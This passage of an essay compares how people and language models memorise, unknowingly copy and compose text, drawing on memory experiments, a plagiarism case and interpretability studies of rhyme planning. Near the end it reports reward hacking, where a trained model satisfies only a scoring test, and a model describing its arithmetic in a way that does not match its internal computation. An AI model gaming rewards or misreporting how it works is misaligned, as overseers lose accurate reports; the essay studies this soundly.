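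The limit is less reassuring for any particular author, because it applies to the training data as a whole, and novels are a small part of that data. If each of the nearly 200,000 books in Books3 were 80,000 words long, storing them all at two bits per token would take about 43 billion bits. That is only about a sixth of the 250 billion available, though the model also needs that space for everything else it stores. Llama 3.1 70B probably kept so little of *Sandman Slim* because the book's sentences didn't appear often enough in training, since lack of room can't be the whole reason.

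## What people remember and unknowingly copy

A reader who finishes *Sandman Slim* can usually retell the plot but would struggle to write out a paragraph from memory. Llama 3.1 70B can't reproduce much of the wording either. But people learn some texts by heart and repeat other people's words and ideas without realising it, so people as well as models recite and copy.

### The meaning outlasts the wording

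Sachs (1967), in *Recognition memory for syntactic and semantic aspects of connected discourse*, measured how quickly people lose the exact wording of what they hear. After each recorded passage, participants heard a test sentence and judged whether it was identical to one in the passage. One original sentence was "He sent a letter about it to Galileo, the great Italian scientist." The test sentence might change the meaning, so that Galileo sent the letter, or change only the word order, as in "He sent Galileo, the great Italian scientist, a letter about it."

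When tested immediately, people noticed changes of both meaning and wording. After another 80 syllables, or about half a minute of speech, they still noticed changes of meaning but did little better than chance on changes of wording. Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues (1990), in *Sentence Memory*, tested readers over a longer period. After four days, readers' memory for the exact wording was gone, but their memory for the situation the text described had barely faded.

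In *Remembering* (1932), the psychologist Frederic Bartlett reported experiments on how people retell a story. His participants in Cambridge read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale in which a young man joins a war party in canoes and discovers that his companions are ghosts. They wrote it out from memory after 15 minutes and again after weeks, months or years. The retellings became shorter and more conventional. Canoes became boats, seal hunting became fishing, and some people left out the ghosts. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a story from a general impression and their own expectations.

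Bartlett didn't press his participants to be accurate. When Alan Gauld and Geoffrey Stephenson pressed theirs to be accurate in 1967, they made far fewer changes, so some of Bartlett's participants were probably just telling a good story. But Erik Bergman and Henry Roediger repeated Bartlett's experiment in 1999 and again found that the distortions grew with time.

Language models also lose most of the wording and keep more general information. For example, when GPT-4.1 didn't reproduce the text of *A Game of Thrones*, it continued the story in its own words. But a reader normally needs the exact words only until they have understood them, while pretraining rewards a model for predicting those exact words. The model loses them because it lacks the capacity to store them or has seen them too few times.

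### People who keep the words

Professional actors have to learn their lines exactly, but they don't usually begin by drilling the words. Helga Noice, a psychologist, and Tony Noice, an actor and director, found that actors first work out why a character would say a line in that particular way. Much of the wording then follows from that reason.

Other people memorise texts by repetition. Muslims who learn the whole Qur'an by heart can recite about 77,000 words of Arabic, roughly the length of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Learning it usually takes years, and they have to keep reciting it afterwards to retain it. Many don't speak Arabic. Reciters of the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, also practise the words in patterns, such as first-second, second-first, first-second, which makes it harder to drop or swap a word unnoticed.

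David Rubin's *Memory in Oral Traditions* (1995) explains how songs and poems survive without writing. Rhyme, rhythm and meaning each limit which word can come next, and together they may leave only one. Few people say "steel" when asked for a building material, or when asked for a word that rhymes with "eel", but almost everyone says it when asked for a building material that rhymes with "eel". A language model's context similarly narrows its choice of the next token.

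Oral epics are much longer than songs, and their verse leaves the singer more freedom. In the 1930s, Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded epic singers in Yugoslavia, some of whom insisted that they repeated an epic word for word. In the recordings, they told the same story in different lines. Without a written text to check against, a singer could sincerely consider two such versions the same.

Repetition helps both people and language models retain exact wording, and both seem to retrieve memorised text in a similar way. In a 1977 study by Rubin, people who tried to write out Psalm 23 or Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech tended to produce the exact words up to some point and then stop, rather than continue in paraphrase. Each phrase apparently reminded them of the next, much as the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D" was enough for Llama 3.1 70B to begin reproducing *Harry Potter*.

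People who learn a text by heart usually choose it and know that they are reciting it. Whether a model memorises a text depends largely on how often the text recurs in its training data. People can also remember a sentence after reading or hearing it once. Janice Keenan and her colleagues found in 1977 that people who had attended a lunchtime discussion remembered the exact wording of jokes and personal jibes far better than that of neutral remarks. A reader might remember Kafka's opening sentence after one reading for similar reasons, but a single appearance in pretraining changes a model's weights only slightly.

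### Copying by mistake

Cryptomnesia means mistaking a memory for a new idea of one's own. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy devised the standard experiment in 1989. People in groups of four took turns naming members of a category. Each person then tried to recall only their own answers, and finally to think of ones that nobody had given.

The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014) quotes the psychologist Ronald Kellogg's summary of the results. When recalling their own answers, 75 per cent of participants included at least one of somebody else's, and 70 per cent repeated an old answer when they were supposed to give new ones. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) gives a rate of 3 to 9 per cent of cases. These figures are compatible, because a person with an 8 per cent chance of a slip on each of 16 answers has about a 74 per cent chance of making at least one.

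Brown and Murphy required people to give a fixed number of answers, so some may have knowingly used other people's to reach it. In *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) let participants stop whenever they liked. They also studied how often people mistakenly credit their own ideas to others, which earlier researchers had mostly neglected.

In the first experiment, pairs of students took turns thinking of words that began with two given letters, such as "BE". After three minutes of Sudoku, each student tried to recall their own words for half of the letter pairs and their partner's words for the other half. Later pairs of students named fruits, sports and items in other categories, and returned after a day and again after a week. The table shows the share of recalled ideas that people attributed to the wrong person.

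| Task | Delay | Partner's ideas taken for one's own | Own ideas taken for the partner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from two letters | 3 minutes | 16.9% | 11.3% |
| Categories, recalling one person's ideas | 1 day | 9.0% | 13.6% |
| Categories, recalling one person's ideas | 1 week | 24.3% | 27.3% |
| Categories, sorting ideas into two columns | 1 day | 9.4% | 6.3% |
| Categories, sorting ideas into two columns | 1 week | 22.1% | 17.2% |

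Mistakes became much more common after a week, but people credited their own ideas to others about as often as they claimed others' ideas as their own. They seem to forget whose idea it was rather than tend to steal. The table shows only group averages from 19 to 40 students per experiment, so the percentages are rough.

Some of this apparent copying is coincidence, as with five-word matches between a model's output and a book. Someone listing fruits may think of "apple" whether or not a partner said it. But according to Hollins and colleagues, Brown and Murphy found more copying than chance would produce, and many later experiments have had the same result.

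Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, studied what makes copying more likely. They asked for unusual uses of objects, which are less obvious answers than fruits. Students in groups of four each thought of four uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. They then imagined some of the group's ideas, wrote three improvements to some others, and didn't see the rest again. A week later, they tried to recall their own ideas and then to produce 16 new ones.

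On average, the 27 students who came back recalled about nine of their own ideas and claimed three and a half of other people's as their own. They had improved most of the ideas they claimed. Almost three out of 16 supposedly new ideas had come up the week before. A second experiment, on ways to improve student life, found slightly more copying in recall and slightly less among the new ideas.

Students copied ideas they had improved for an older person's use as much as ideas they had improved for their own, so they weren't claiming ideas just because they had made them personally useful. Imagining an idea didn't significantly increase copying in recall. Perfect and Stark also report that in earlier work, improving an idea twice led to as much as 13 times the usual copying, and offering money for avoiding mistakes didn't remove the effect of improving.

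Other conditions also affect unknowing copying. *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993) found substantially more copying in a word-search puzzle than in Brown and Murphy's experiment. *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* found that distraction and similarity between sources affected how often people mistook others' responses for their own. A partner's apparent expertise affected which old ideas people later offered as new, but not which ideas they recalled as their own.

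These results complicate the contrast between human learning and machine copying. The students who copied most had been working on the ideas, which is roughly what people mean when they say a writer has made an influence their own.

### How people judge where an idea came from

The usual explanation of cryptomnesia is source monitoring, the process by which people judge where a thought came from. Memories aren't reliably labelled with their source, so people infer it from features such as a voice, a place or a memory of having struggled with the problem. If these clues are weak, they may rely on how familiar the idea feels or how easily it comes to mind. A 2013 review, *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas*, describes this as the most plausible account.

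It explains particularly well why improving someone else's idea can lead people to remember it as their own. Thinking of improvements leaves a memory of mental effort, which people later mistake for the effort of coming up with the idea. Picturing someone else's idea, such as using a brick as a doorstop, leaves a mental image, which is easier to distinguish from a memory of inventing the idea.

*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested source memory with a chatbot as the partner. For each of eight problems, 184 people entered five short ideas, either their own or the chatbot's. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, alone or with the chatbot. A week later they saw the sentences and said which ideas and sentences they had produced alone. The figures are the researchers' estimates for people who remembered working on the solution.

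| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | Participant alone | 92.4% |
| Participant alone | With chatbot | 64.0% |
| With chatbot | Participant alone | 37.7% |
| With chatbot | With chatbot | 79.3% |

When people had written up the chatbot's idea themselves, they did worse than chance at identifying whose idea it was. They probably remembered writing the sentence and assumed that the idea was theirs too. The test made this mistake more likely because it showed them the sentence without the original idea, but writers who return to an old draft are in much the same position.

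### "My Sweet Lord"

The best-known case of cryptomnesia outside a laboratory is George Harrison's 1970 song "My Sweet Lord". The copyright owner of "He's So Fine", the Chiffons' 1963 hit, sued him for copying it. In *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* (1976), Judge Richard Owen compared the songs almost note by note.

"He's So Fine" consists essentially of a three-note phrase (sol-mi-re) played four times, then a five-note phrase (sol-la-do-la-do) played four times. "My Sweet Lord" has the first phrase four times and the second three times, with a different passage of about the same length in place of the fourth. The harmonies are identical, and both songs add the same grace note, a brief ornamental note, to the second repetition of the second phrase. The legal commentator Charles Cronin likens this detail to a copied mistake. The individual phrases were common property,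 but Harrison's own expert witness had never come across this sequence elsewhere.

Harrison testified that he had slipped away from a press conference in Copenhagen and begun to sing "Hallelujah" and "Hare Krishna" over two guitar chords. He and his group developed the song together, and the singer Billy Preston recorded it in London about a week later. Harrison couldn't remember who had come up with the crucial notes. Owen believed that neither man had knowingly used the older song. He concluded that Harrison had liked the combination because his subconscious knew that it "already had worked in a song his conscious mind did not remember". This was still copyright infringement, because Harrison had had access to the older song and had in effect rewritten it with different words.

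The story fits the experiments well. Harrison had heard a catchy tune years earlier, and he arrived at his own version while busy working out a song with other people. But Owen inferred the memory from the similarity of the songs, as researchers do from a model's output. Unlike the researchers, he had no negative control, because nobody could find out what Harrison would have written if he had never heard the Chiffons.

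### How much people keep

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much information people retain over a lifetime. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains the method. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took sensitive memory tests minutes or days later. He compared their scores with what people could guess without having studied the material, converted the difference into bits, and divided by the study time. The result was about two bits per second for every kind of material.

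At that rate, 70 years of sixteen-hour days would give about 3 billion bits before any forgetting. Landauer's estimate was about a billion, and Merkle thinks it is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that people retain information in daily life about as well as they do in experiments, and it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. It also shouldn't be treated as the brain's capacity, as Landauer indicated in the title of his follow-up, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

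At two bits per second, a reader can't retain the exact wording of a book. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would retain about half a bit per word. Retaining the exact text would take about 2.7 bits per word, more than five times as much, even if the reader's knowledge of English made each token as predictable as the previous section assumed for a model. Landauer's figure is therefore consistent with Sachs's experiment, in which listeners remembered the meaning but not the exact words.

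Llama 3.1 70B could hold about 250 billion bits by Morris and colleagues' estimate, which is 250 times Landauer's figure for a person. But that is only about 0.02 bits per word of its training data, while a person who hears and reads 1.1 billion words in a lifetime has nearly one bit per word. Even if only a tenth of what people remember came from language, they would keep about four times as much per word as the model.

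The comparison is very rough, because Landauer measured what people could show on tests, while Morris and colleagues measured how much random data small models could store. But it suggests that people keep a larger share of what they read, although models train on vastly more text and keep more in total.

Tests can also miss what people have stored. In *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (2021), Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues describe how Richard Atkinson relearned lists of words he had first learned for his dissertation 67 years earlier. He didn't recognise them, yet he learned them considerably better in their original order than in a scrambled one. This is only one person's case, but it is comparable to a model having memorised a passage that nobody has managed to extract.

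### People and models on the same tests

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) also compared people and models on the same ten memory tasks, including recalling lists of digits, retelling a short story and remembering routes on a map. The 50 people could recall 6.88 digits on average. All nine models recalled lists of up to 20 digits perfectly and were close to perfect on the other tasks.

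The researchers then reminded the models that people have limited memories and told them to behave accordingly. The models made mistakes, but they imitated human forgetfulness poorly. Of their wrong answers, 87 per cent still had the right number of digits, compared with 55 per cent of people's. People also tended to make several errors in a row, whereas the models often changed one or two digits in the middle.

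Other studies have found closer similarities. People who study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", often think they also saw "sleep". Models make this mistake too, according to *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), although their recall is nearly perfect. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-J, an older model, remembered facts at the beginning and end of a list best, as people do. It attributes this pattern to what the model learned from the statistics of human writing. If so, the similarity doesn't show that the underlying mechanisms are alike.

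All these experiments put the material in the prompt, where a model can consult every word while it answers. This is more like giving people an open-book test than asking what they remember from a book they read last year. A fairer test would compare the passages people remember long after reading a book with those a model retains in its weights after training on it. The existing evidence suggests some overlap, since both are good at recalling famous quotations, but it doesn't show whether they would also forget the same things.

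### Noticing a copy

A model's weights don't normally record which document a phrase came from. The model can name the author of a famous line because many texts mention the two together, but it has no memory of reading the line, so it lacks most of the clues that people use in source monitoring. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) uses the term "automated plagiarism" for the reuse of scientific literature without the citations that would reveal it, regardless of the user's intent. This description fits a model that writes from its weights alone, but a model with a search tool can look for a source and cite it.

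People have more clues than a model does about whether they are remembering or inventing, but the experiments show that they often misread them. A tune that comes easily to a songwriter may be a memory, but the ease can equally feel like inspiration. A model provides better evidence in one respect, because near-certainty about every token can reveal that it is reciting.

Outsiders can also check a model's output more thoroughly than a person's. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMoTrace, for example, searches the training data of the institute's own open models for passages that match their output. There is no comparable record of everything Harrison had heard by 1970. But most commercial developers don't publish their training data.

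People are better than models at learning from the discovery that they have copied something. After the lawsuit, Harrison said he had become paranoid about writing songs, for fear of using somebody else's notes. If a user points out that a model has copied a passage, the model can apologise and rewrite it, but its weights stay the same, so it may give the next user the same passage. It is up to the developers to prevent that by blocking the output or training the model further.

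## How each produces a new piece, step by step

A rhymed couplet, two lines whose last words rhyme, is short enough to follow from the first word to the last. Whether a person or a language model writes it, the second line has to make sense and rhyme with the first.

### A person looking for a rhyme

A person writing a couplet typically thinks of a few rhymes, tries a line that leads to one of them, and changes it if it sounds wrong. *Human versus artificial creativity* (Holyoak, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of these steps. Holyoak, a psychologist and published poet, describes how he wrote "The Sifter", an 18-line poem, over three and a half months. Twelve of its lines follow a rhyme scheme, though the poem isn't in couplets.

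Holyoak's idea took only minutes to form. He was watching a television drama in which a dying prince talks of searching the ashes of his mistakes for a little happiness. Holyoak's house had recently burned down, and he had watched people in protective suits sift through the ruins.

He chose a six-line rhyme pattern partly because he could write the first three lines without settling on any rhymes. The first line ended in "rake". He later found "flake" in a rhyming dictionary, and only then thought of "last year's first snowflake" as an image of something beautiful that could not have survived. It never snows where he lives, so the image came from the sound and not from his experience. For "sifter", he rejected "drifter" as forced and too obvious, and chose "laughter", which only half rhymes.

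A bigger obstacle than rhyme was fitting scraps of memory into orderly verse, and for about three months he couldn't see how to do it. Then some sea grass he had seen in Sweden reminded him of classical Chinese poems he had once translated, and he decided to alternate formal stanzas with short, bare ones. Several weeks later he finished the poem over a few days, and it turned out more hopeful than he had intended.

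This is one poet's account of one poem, and it relies on introspection, though Holyoak made notes as soon as he had finished. Experiments on other tasks show some of the same steps. In the brain-scanner study by Benedek and colleagues, people took an average of 6.7 seconds to name a use they already knew and 8.7 seconds to name one they had just thought of.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Content categorization for memory retrieval*, asked 14 design students to think aloud for 35 minutes while they designed a desk and chair for a library. The team picked out 172 statements in which the students recalled something. Some were about existing library furniture, and others were about aircraft seats, plasticine or noisy people in libraries. The students evidently drew on their own experience as well as earlier designs, although thinking aloud misses whatever people don't say.

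### How examples steer people

What people remember also limits what they make. In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward asked students to draw animals from a distant planet quite unlike Earth. Most of the animals had eyes, legs and matching left and right sides. Students told that the animal had feathers tended to add wings and a beak. David Rubin and Theda Kontis had earlier found that people asked to design new coins produced designs very like the old ones.

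In these experiments people relied on what they already knew. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, tested the effect of examples people had just seen. Participants imagined and sketched new creatures and toys, some after seeing three examples. The example creatures all had four legs, antennae and a tail. In all three experiments, people who had seen examples were more likely to use the features the examples shared than people who had seen none. Spending more than twenty minutes on another task in between did not significantly reduce the effect, and it persisted when the researchers asked for designs very different from the examples.

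Examples can also make people's work more creative. In *Imitation, Inspiration, and Creation* (2017), Takeshi Okada and Kentaro Ishibashi had Japanese undergraduates copy an artist's unfamiliar abstract drawing and then make an original one. The students' original drawings didn't look like the artist's, and were more creative than those of students who had copied nothing. Looking at an unfamiliar work for a long time also helped, but copying work in a familiar style or merely thinking about other ways to draw did not.

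Okada and Ishibashi's explanation is that close contact with an unfamiliar style loosens people's assumptions about what a drawing should be. The creatures in the older experiment were familiar enough to leave those assumptions unchanged, which may be why people borrowed their parts. García Márquez's response to Kafka looks much more like the Japanese result, since he learned from *The Metamorphosis* that he was allowed to write such things, and didn't borrow its insect.

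Language models also follow examples, since putting a few in the prompt is a standard way to get more of the same. So a model that draws six-legged aliens after seeing some is behaving much as people do. A harder test would be to show a model an unfamiliar style, ask for something original, and see whether the result resembles the example, the model's usual work or neither.

### How a model reached "rabbit"

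A model writes a couplet one token at a time, and the user sees only those tokens. This suggests it might improvise, writing most of the second line without regard to the rhyme and choosing a suitable word at the end. It might instead choose a rhyme before starting the line and write towards it, which researchers call planning. "Planning" is shorthand here and doesn't imply that the model is aware of anything.

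Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the answer inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, where they work. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its most probable continuation was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To see how the model got there, the researchers built a substitute model that imitates the original's internal calculations using 30 million features. A feature is a component that switches on for something fairly specific, often a recognisable concept such as a particular word or a rhyming sound. They then worked backwards from "rabbit" to find the features that had contributed to it.

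The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise. The word "it" had activated features for its sound, which then activated features for words that would rhyme. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like" in the middle of the second line, through features for comparisons.

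A trace of this kind only suggests a mechanism, so the researchers intervened in the real model. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line to suit a different ending. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes one result, "His hunger was a powerful habit." In 25 other poems, the researchers activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. One of these poems began with a line about books that ended in "delight". With "green" activated, the model continued, "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green." The new line didn't rhyme, but it made sense and led to the chosen word.

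The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the substitute misses some of what the model does. They say their tracing gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are the successes. Inserting "green" shows only that a word at the line break can control the line, not that one normally does. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence on this point, because the model had produced that word by itself.

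### Whether other models plan

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) have since repeated the carrot couplet experiment on a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of the model to describe the model's internal state in words and another to turn the description back into an internal state. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese, and then shifted the model's internal state to match. One resulting line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse."

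The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd. The descriptions are also unreliable. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that quoted a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. The change in the model's output is therefore much better evidence of a plan than the description is.

Other researchers have tested the idea on open-weight models, with mixed results. Maar and colleagues studied 23 of these models, with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's internal state over many first lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference between the two averages to the model's state at the end of a new first line. One model had followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the researchers pushed it towards rhymes for "light", it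 wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", changing the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes it both to produce that word and to write earlier text that fits the word. Their largest model, with 14 billion weights, met this standard in a very simple case. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", its representation of "accountant" caused it to write "an" first.

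In couplets, models from the same family usually met only half of the standard. Changing the rhyme sound at the end of the first line often changed the final word of the second, but the words before it didn't lead up to it. The larger models seemed to generate most of the line without using the rhyme, detect that the line was nearly over, and only then retrieve the sound from the first line. Plenty of people write birthday verses in a similar way, improvising most of the line and finding the rhyme near the end.

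The two studies tested some of the same models, so their results need reconciling. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line prepares for its ending by deleting the first line and the final word, then asking the model for a new final word. The model chose one with the intended rhyme more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the final word. That push may have been so strong that the preceding words had little further effect on the choice. If so, the lines do prepare for their endings, but only weakly.

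Researchers also disagree about where the rhyme is stored. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from a model's internal state at the line break. The classifiers were more accurate on larger models. But when Ma and Rui replaced that state with one from a couplet with another rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched rhymes. The other models held information about the rhyme at the line break but didn't use it, and relied on the last word of the first line throughout. A model that improvises also has to use that word to find a rhyme, so that word's influence is not by itself evidence of planning.

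Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the original finding in four small open models and could not. Inserting a rhyming word at the line break usually made it the first word of the next line without changing the rhyme. He thinks this limits how far the finding extends but doesn't refute it, because his models are far smaller than Claude and he had to search for features differently. He also notes that Lindsey and colleagues don't report how strongly they activated their features.

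| Study | Model | Change inside the model | Lines that followed the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | inserted a word at the line break | 70% |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | edited "rabbit" to "mouse" at the line break | about 50%, one couplet |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 8 to 14 billion weights | changed the rhyme sound at the end of line one | about 40% |
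| Ma and Rui | Gemma-3-27B | replaced the state at the line break | 63% |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | replaced the state at the line break | almost none |
| Jacopin | small open models, up to 2.6 billion weights | replaced the state at the line break | 11 of 1,260, against 4 with no change |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the interventions differ in strength and the models differ in how well they normally rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen's largest model produced a true rhyme only about 60 per cent of the time without intervention. But the table does show that some models write towards a rhyme at least some of the time, while others find it late.

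### Whether a model only picks the next word

The claim that a model only picks the next word is true of its output, since it adds one token and then calculates again. It is false if it means that nothing beyond the next word affects the choice. Indeed, predicting the next word well can require a guess about the end of the line. Suppose that every possible second line of the carrot couplet ends in either "rabbit" or "habit". The probability that its fourth word is "like" is then:

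P(like) = P(rabbit) × P(like, if the line ends in rabbit) + P(habit) × P(like, if the line ends in habit)

If 60 per cent of lines end in "rabbit", and "like" is the fourth word in half of those lines and 5 per cent of the others, the probability that the fourth word is "like" is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.32. Ruling out "rabbit" lowers this probability to 0.05. This is roughly what happened when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and the comparison disappeared from the line.

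The formula is a rule of probability that holds for any text, so it doesn't prove that a model calculates this way. It does explain why training on next-word prediction could produce planning. The poets whose work is in the training data often had a rhyme in mind as they wrote, so a model that predicts the rhyme early will predict their other words better.

The plan can also last beyond a single step. When a model calculates each new token, it can use the internal states it computed for earlier positions, including the line break, so it doesn't have to work out "rabbit" again at every word.

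However, these plans are short, and a model doesn't always make them. Ma and Rui ran the same kind of test on ordinary text. The internal state predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than word frequencies did, although the rhyme in a couplet was also eight tokens away on average. A plan for the last word of a line is also much smaller than a plan for a novel, and none of these experiments tested anything longer than a short poem.

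### Drafting and revising

A model that answers immediately can't take back a word. If it has started a line that has to end in "orange", it must either break the rhyme or finish badly. Many current models avoid this problem by writing out some reasoning before they answer. Such a model can list rhymes for "grab it", try two versions of the line, note that one has too many syllables, and give the user only the other. It still writes one token at a time, but the discarded attempts stay in the text it works from, so they can influence the final version.

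This is much closer to what Holyoak did when he tried "drifter" and settled on "laughter", though what prompts a revision still differs. When Holyoak asked GPT-5 for an 18-line poem on the prince's words, it began writing after about 15 seconds and finished a few seconds later. Some of the wait may have been hidden drafting. He explains the poem's rhymes using the findings from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is a reasonable guess, but nobody had looked inside GPT-5 as it wrote.

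Holyoak's poem changed because unrelated things, such as a trip to Sweden, kept happening to him while it was unfinished. With more time, the model could have produced more drafts, but it would still have had only the prompt, its weights and whatever it had written or looked up so far to work with. A user could supply new material every week for three months, but would then be choosing what the model came across.

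A model's written reasoning also may not describe how it reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One set of features inside the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When they asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. A model that calls a rhyme "too obvious" may likewise be repeating what critics write. Drafts and comments are still useful because they change what the model writes next, even if the comments are poor evidence of why it writes it.

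Human testimony has a similar weakness, as Holyoak acknowledges when he says that unconscious activity no doubt mattered too. He wrote in his notes that he found "drifter" too obvious, but we can't tell from them whether that was why he dropped it or an explanation he thought of afterwards.

### Learning from its own attempts

Until a few years ago, a model's ability to write couplets came almost entirely from text that people had written, plus some human ratings. With reinforcement learning, a model can now learn without a correct answer to copy. It makes an attempt, a program or another model scores the result, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

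Suppose that the model writes four second lines for the carrot couplet and a program gives 1 point to any line that rhymes and has the right number of syllables. One line passes. The average score is 0.25, so a common method, in its simplest form, gives the following results:

successful line: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75

each failed line: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

Training then adjusts the weights to make every token of the successful line more likely and every token of the failed lines less likely. Repeating this over many prompts can teach the model to rhyme reliably without showing it another poem.

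Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same approach to teach their model to describe internal states in words. There were no correct descriptions to imitate, because nobody knew what the states meant. The model first learned from another Claude model's summaries of ordinary text. It then wrote its own descriptions and earned a higher reward when a partner model could reconstruct the original state from them more accurately. The share of the variation that the pair could reconstruct rose from 30–40 per cent to 60–80 per cent. The partner was also learning, so not all of this gain came from better descriptions.

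Reinforcement learning may also encourage planning. In pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" is given the correct "an" and continues from there. Hanna and Ameisen suggest, but did not test, that planning is more useful to a model when it has to continue from its own mistakes, as it does when it learns from its own attempts. Maar and colleagues found more planning in models after post-training than before it. This is consistent with the suggestion, but post-training includes methods other than reinforcement learning, and the post-trained models were also better at rhyming.

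This resembles practice. A person who writes fifty couplets and keeps noticing which ones work will get better, and the improvement will carry over to the fifty-first. The model's improvement carries over too, because its weights have changed. But a model must first learn a good deal from text before its attempts are worth scoring.

The feedback is less specific for the model, though. In the example above, every token in a failed line gets the same penalty, so a good opening is penalized for a bad rhyme. Such errors average out only over many attempts. Holyoak could see at once that "drifter" was the problem and keep the rest of the stanza. More elaborate methods can score individual steps, but someone still has to supply a way to do so.

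People who practise can also value a result they weren't aiming for. Holyoak set out to write a poem of resignation, noticed afterwards that it ended more hopefully, and still judged it valuable. A reward for rhyme and metre doesn't favour a line that is better for breaking both. A model trained on that reward may also learn to satisfy only the test, for example by ending every couplet with "day" and "way". The descriptions of internal states had a fault of this kind. They became more informative but still contained invented details, and the reward didn't require them to be true. Students who write to please an examiner do much the same, but they usually know there are other ways to write.

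### Which steps match

Human poets and language models are most alike when they find a rhyme and write towards it. Holyoak's "flake" led to a snowflake, and Claude's "rabbit" led to a comparison about hunger. In both cases, a word that had to come last helped determine the words before it. The rhyme word played the same role for both, although Holyoak found his in a dictionary and Claude's came from learned associations between sounds and words. This similarity holds only for some models. A reasoning model that replaces a weak draft with a better one also does the same job as a poet who revises, even if the mechanism differs.

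Human writers and language models both choose words, but the similarity is mostly in name. When a model has given "rabbit" a probability of 0.6 and "habit" 0.4, the sampling procedure draws one at random without comparing their merits, so any judgement must lie in the probabilities. Practice is partly similar, because people and models both improve through their own attempts, but a model in training usually can't decide what to practise or what would count as doing well.

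It is still largely unknown how language models or poets judge a line. Researchers can suppress "rabbit" in a model and watch the line change, but they can't comparably remove one word from a poet's mind while the poet writes a couplet. The model is therefore easier to study in this respect, but experiments have mostly examined which word ends the line and very little whether the line is good. Holyoak can report that "drifter" was too obvious, but he can't explain why it seemed so.

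## How new the results are

Researchers know little about how a poet or a model judges a line, but they can compare the finished line with what other people had already written. If models only rearrange their sources while people go beyond them, the difference should show up in their work. This is hard to test because new writing isn't necessarily good, and a good text can express new ideas in familiar wording.

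### Matching a text against the web

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, proposed a measure of new wording, the Creativity Index. A program searches about 900 million web documents for runs of words that match a text. A word in the text counts as new if it isn't part of any matching run of at least a given length. The index adds up the share of new words over a range of minimum lengths, so texts with fewer and shorter matches score higher.

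Take the invented sentence "She opened the door and the moon apologised". Suppose that the longest runs of its words on the web are "she opened the door and the" and "and the moon". A toy version of the index, with minimum lengths from three to seven words, works like this:

| Minimum length of a match | New words | Share of the eight words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | apologised | 0.125 |
| 4 | moon, apologised | 0.25 |
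| 5 | moon, apologised | 0.25 |
| 6 | moon, apologised | 0.25 |
| 7 | all eight | 1 |

The sentence scores 1.875 out of a possible 5.

Lu and colleagues gave ChatGPT, Llama 2 and other models of that period the first sentence of an existing novel, poem or speech and asked them to write several paragraphs. Professional authors and famous speakers scored higher than the models by 52.2 per cent for novels, 31.1 per cent for poems and 115.3 per cent for speeches, an average of 66.2 per cent. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference. The models' matches also came from fewer web documents, since about 13 could account for half the words in a model's text, compared with about 41 for a person's.

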